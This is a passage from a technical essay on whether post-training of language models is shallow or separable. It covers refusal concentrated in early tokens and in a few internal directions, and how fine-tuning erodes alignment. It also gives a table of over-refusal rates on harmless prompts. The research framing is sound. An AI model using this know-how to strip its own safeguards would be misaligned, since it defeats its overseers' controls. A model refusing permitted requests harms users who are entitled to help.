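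Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs of three kinds. The first contained a compressed prompt, the second contained compressed training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model before answering, and the third contained the weights of a small trained adapter, stored at 16 bits or fewer per weight. The length includes the Python script and whatever data or weights it loads, but excludes standard software libraries and the work of finding the program. An adapter trained on 395,000 maths examples therefore adds only its own size to the length.

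Three pretrained models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), mostly the script itself, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%.

The researchers needed much longer programs to get their best scores from a pretrained model. For Olmo 3 7B, scores levelled off at program lengths of about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, scores on GSM8K levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to store all of the model's weights at 16 bits each. The best program therefore apparently replaced the weights completely.

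When the researchers started from post-trained versions of the same models, programs longer than about one kilobyte hardly improved the score. Post-training had therefore shortened the program needed by a factor of about 500 for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, 2,500 on IFEval, and several million for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining much easier to reach.

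This supports much of the shallow view. If half a kilobyte is enough to reach most of the performance, it can't contain much new mathematics, and the pretrained weights must have supplied nearly everything. The evidence is also firmer on this side, because every measured length is an upper bound. A short program proves that a short one is possible, while the gigabyte figure may overstate the true requirement because the search could have missed a shorter program.

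There is also some evidence for the other side. With SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score was 58.4% from the pretrained model and 82.8% from the post-trained one, so even replacing all the pretrained weights with ones fine-tuned on maths problems didn't match post-training. That post-training was not a small intervention, as it used about 150 gigabytes of data. However, the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers say could explain part of the shortening. If so, some of the programs were short because post-training had already taught the task.

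Task complexity also doesn't measure whether a change is separable. The score covers only one task, so a half-kilobyte program that raised GSM8K performance but ruined the model's ability to use French would count as a success.

A change to only the last layer of a network can also take more information to specify than one that affects the whole network. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* treats knowledge as superficial if a base model can express it after training only its final linear layer, and finds that such training is not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo 3 7B. Changing only the last layer gave neither high accuracy nor a short program, and programs that could affect the whole network did better with fewer bits.

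### Refusal in early tokens and few directions

In safety research, "shallow" usually refers to how far into a reply the effects of alignment reach. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. The paper compares the token probabilities of aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with those of their base models on the text of harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more in the first few tokens than later on.

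One reason may be that changing later tokens does little to improve the reply. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a small change at one point in a reply affects the probability $p$, given the text so far, that the whole reply is acceptable. The effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 once the opening has made a refusal 99% certain. A model whose first words nearly determine the outcome therefore gets very little training signal about the rest of the reply.

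How far alignment extends into a response depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard form on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged form lowered the probability of unsafe text 2.7 times as much. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request in writing before deciding whether to help. The difference between that model and an unaligned one was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of at the first few tokens.

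A model's internal state can also distinguish a harmful reply from a harmless one without the model acting on the difference. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn at various points in a reply and read the model's internal state at those tokens. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly those states distinguished it from a harmless one. Safety training can therefore look shallow in the output even when the model's internal state continues to distinguish harmful content throughout the reply. Laubrock similarly found that probes could read information that the models' answers did not use.

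Researchers have found that, in some models, a few internal directions largely control whether the model refuses. This doesn't show that refusal is a simple, low-dimensional addition, because a behaviour can be simple to control without having a simple representation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different internal directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request or asking for missing details. Strengthening any of these directions made the models refuse more often, with much the same side effect on harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the models refused. They also found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and more specialised features for particular styles.

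The way a model computes refusal also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B base models using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that reason about whether a request is safe, and preference optimization. In all three models, the refusal direction from fine-tuning with reasoning differed more from the other two methods' directions than those two differed from each other. The components that mattered most also changed with the method in Llama, where ordinary fine-tuning relied heavily on one attention head and the other two methods relied more on feed-forward layers. In Qwen3, feed-forward layers dominated under all three methods.

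Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each model refused 250 prompts that look risky but are harmless, a test directly relevant to separability.

| Model | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

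Ordinary fine-tuning also affected responses to harmless requests in every model, while fine-tuning with reasoning had almost no such effect on Gemma. Separability therefore seems to depend on the method and the model. The comparison is not perfectly matched because preference optimization needs pairs of replies and used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also pushed the models' activations towards refusal and measured general knowledge on 200 MMLU questions. In Llama with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% under a moderate push and to zero under a stronger one. In Gemma it stayed between 53% and 55%. Refusal and knowledge appear to overlap in Llama and to be largely separate in Gemma, though a push of the same nominal strength can disturb one model more than another. None of the three methods produced refusal that was spread over many components,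 separate from general ability and correctable by small local edits.

### How easily later training reverses the change

Another argument for the shallow view is that later fine-tuning can weaken alignment, sometimes even when the new data look harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that models are "elastic", meaning that under further training they tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining and lose the one they learned in alignment. It attributes this to the much larger amount of data used in pretraining. SmolLM3's pretraining, for example, used about 32 terabytes of text and its post-training about 150 gigabytes, a ratio of more than 200 to one. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, although the researchers did not test it across a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

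How quickly a model's alignment training can be reversed is a poor measure of how much that training changed it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the same research as finding that models with more alignment training started out better behaved but deteriorated faster under contrary training. On the elastic account, a larger departure from the pretrained state creates a stronger pull back towards it.

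Reversal may also be incomplete. Huang, Chen and Dong aligned models, let later fine-tuning weaken the alignment, and then repeated the original alignment training. The models recovered faster than they had first learned, whether the training targeted safety behaviour, emergent misalignment or the sentiment of their text. The alignment had faded by the usual tests, but some of it remained in the weights. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues restored a model's ability to take the other side with a few updates. So even if a behaviour is easy to suppress, it may not be a layer that can be removed.

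### How much a successful transfer should change someone's mind

These distinctions make it possible to say what transfer is worth as evidence. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. On one, post-training is separable. On the other, it is entangled with the rest of the model, but the change is small enough for its effects to be nearly linear, so that it adds up by the Taylor argument. Both predict that a delta will usually work on a closely related base. Suppose the separable hypothesis gives success a probability of 0.95 and the entangled one 0.85. These figures are only illustrations. After a successful transfer, the probability that post-training is separable becomes

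$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.50}{0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.85 \times 0.50} \approx 0.53.$$

A result that both hypotheses predict is weak evidence for either. Ten independent successes would raise the probability of separability from 0.50 to about 0.75, but the published experiments reuse a few model families and often the same benchmarks, so they count for less. A single failure would be more informative, lowering the probability from 0.50 to 0.25 with the same figures.

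A defender of separability could object that 0.85 is too high an estimate of how often transfer would succeed if models were entangled, because deltas in the CLIP and diffusion experiments worked better than a linear approximation alone would explain. If an entangled model would allow transfer only half the time, a success raises the probability of separability to 0.66. This is probably the best argument for taking transfer seriously, but its strength depends on how far the recipient is from the donor. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring releases such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where an entangled model should allow transfer almost as reliably as a separable one.

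The five senses of depth also differ in how much transfer can reveal about them.

| Sense of depth | What a successful transfer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the network | Steering through logits shows that developers can apply the correction at the output | Where the change sits, because a weight delta covers every layer and logit steering runs a complete post-trained model |
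| Reach into the answer | The effect lasts long enough to raise scores on tasks with long answers | Whether the delta acts throughout, or starts the answer well and the base model does the rest |
| Information | The old numbers still work on a newer base | Whether far fewer numbers would do |
| Durability | The parts of the base model that the delta uses survived more pretraining | Whether the transferred behaviour would survive later training as well as the native behaviour does |
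| Breadth | The gains extend to every benchmark that rose | Any side effect that nobody tested, which can transfer along with the gains |

A transferred delta is large in information terms, contrary to the usual inference. It has one number for every weight, so for a 70-billion-parameter model it takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. By the measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, that is an extremely long program. Transfer takes little compute because it needs no new training, but that doesn't show that the change is small.

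### Tests that could tell the hypotheses apart

A more useful experiment would test cases where the two hypotheses predict different results. Researchers would post-train an old and a new base model with the same recipe, avoiding the recipe mismatch in the Llama experiments, and add the old model's delta to the new base. They could then compare the new base, its native post-trained version and the transferred model on the same questions. Three outcomes would mean different things.

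| Result for the transferred model | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|
| It has the gains and otherwise behaves like the new base | The delta is separable, at least on the functions tested |
| It has the gains and the same side effects as the native model | The delta adds up but is not separable |
| It has side effects that the native model lacks | The delta interacts with what changed between the two bases |

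The first outcome would be strong evidence for separability. If a separable delta had an 80% chance of producing it and an entangled one a 10% chance, observing it would raise the probability of separability from 0.50 to 0.89.

To count flips, researchers would give the new base model worked examples in its prompt, then count the questions that it and the native model answer correctly but the transferred model gets wrong. They would also need to measure how often answers change between runs of the same model. Nguyen and colleagues ran one post-trained Gemma model twice with matched settings, hardware and software, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. That figure comes from borderline refusals and may not apply to maths or factual questions. Still, a 9% disagreement between the transferred and native models would mean little if two runs of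 the native model disagreed on 7%.

Calibration is a good test because developers rarely train for it. If the native and transferred models are overconfident by about the same amount, the overconfidence came with the delta. If the transferred model made the gains but kept the base model's calibration, the native model's overconfidence would look like a product of its training run, not a necessary part of becoming an assistant. Given the effect of the chat template, all the models would need the same prompt format.

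Researchers could compare how varied the three models' correct answers are, and how varied the topics are in stories of similar quality. If the loss of variety is built into the delta, the transferred model's stories should be about as uniform as the native model's.

Comparing internal features is a check that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. Researchers could train one dictionary on activations from all three models, then see whether the transferred and native models use the same features on the same text. A random delta with the same length in each layer would show how much change any disturbance of that size causes. If the two models scored the same but used different features, that would suggest they compute their answers differently. Researchers would then have to patch activations between the models to learn whether the difference affects any answers.

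They could also store the delta in fewer and fewer bits and measure how much of the gain and of each side effect remains at each size. If a small version kept the gain but lost the overconfidence, that would be evidence for a detachable core. If both shrank together, as they roughly did when Hu and colleagues blended Gemma's base and instruct weights, the gain and the overconfidence would be harder to separate.

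Another test is to vary the order of training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers tuned models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. The final model's general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially when the safety tuning came first, but when the knowledge tuning came first, the model kept its ability and accuracy and still declined both kinds of prompt.

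Adding two fixed deltas gives the same weights in either order, so fixed deltas can't reproduce this result. The second stage's changes must depend on what the first stage did. Researchers could train each behaviour separately from the same starting model, add the two deltas, and compare the resulting model with the models trained in each order. If the changes are separable, all three models should behave almost alike.
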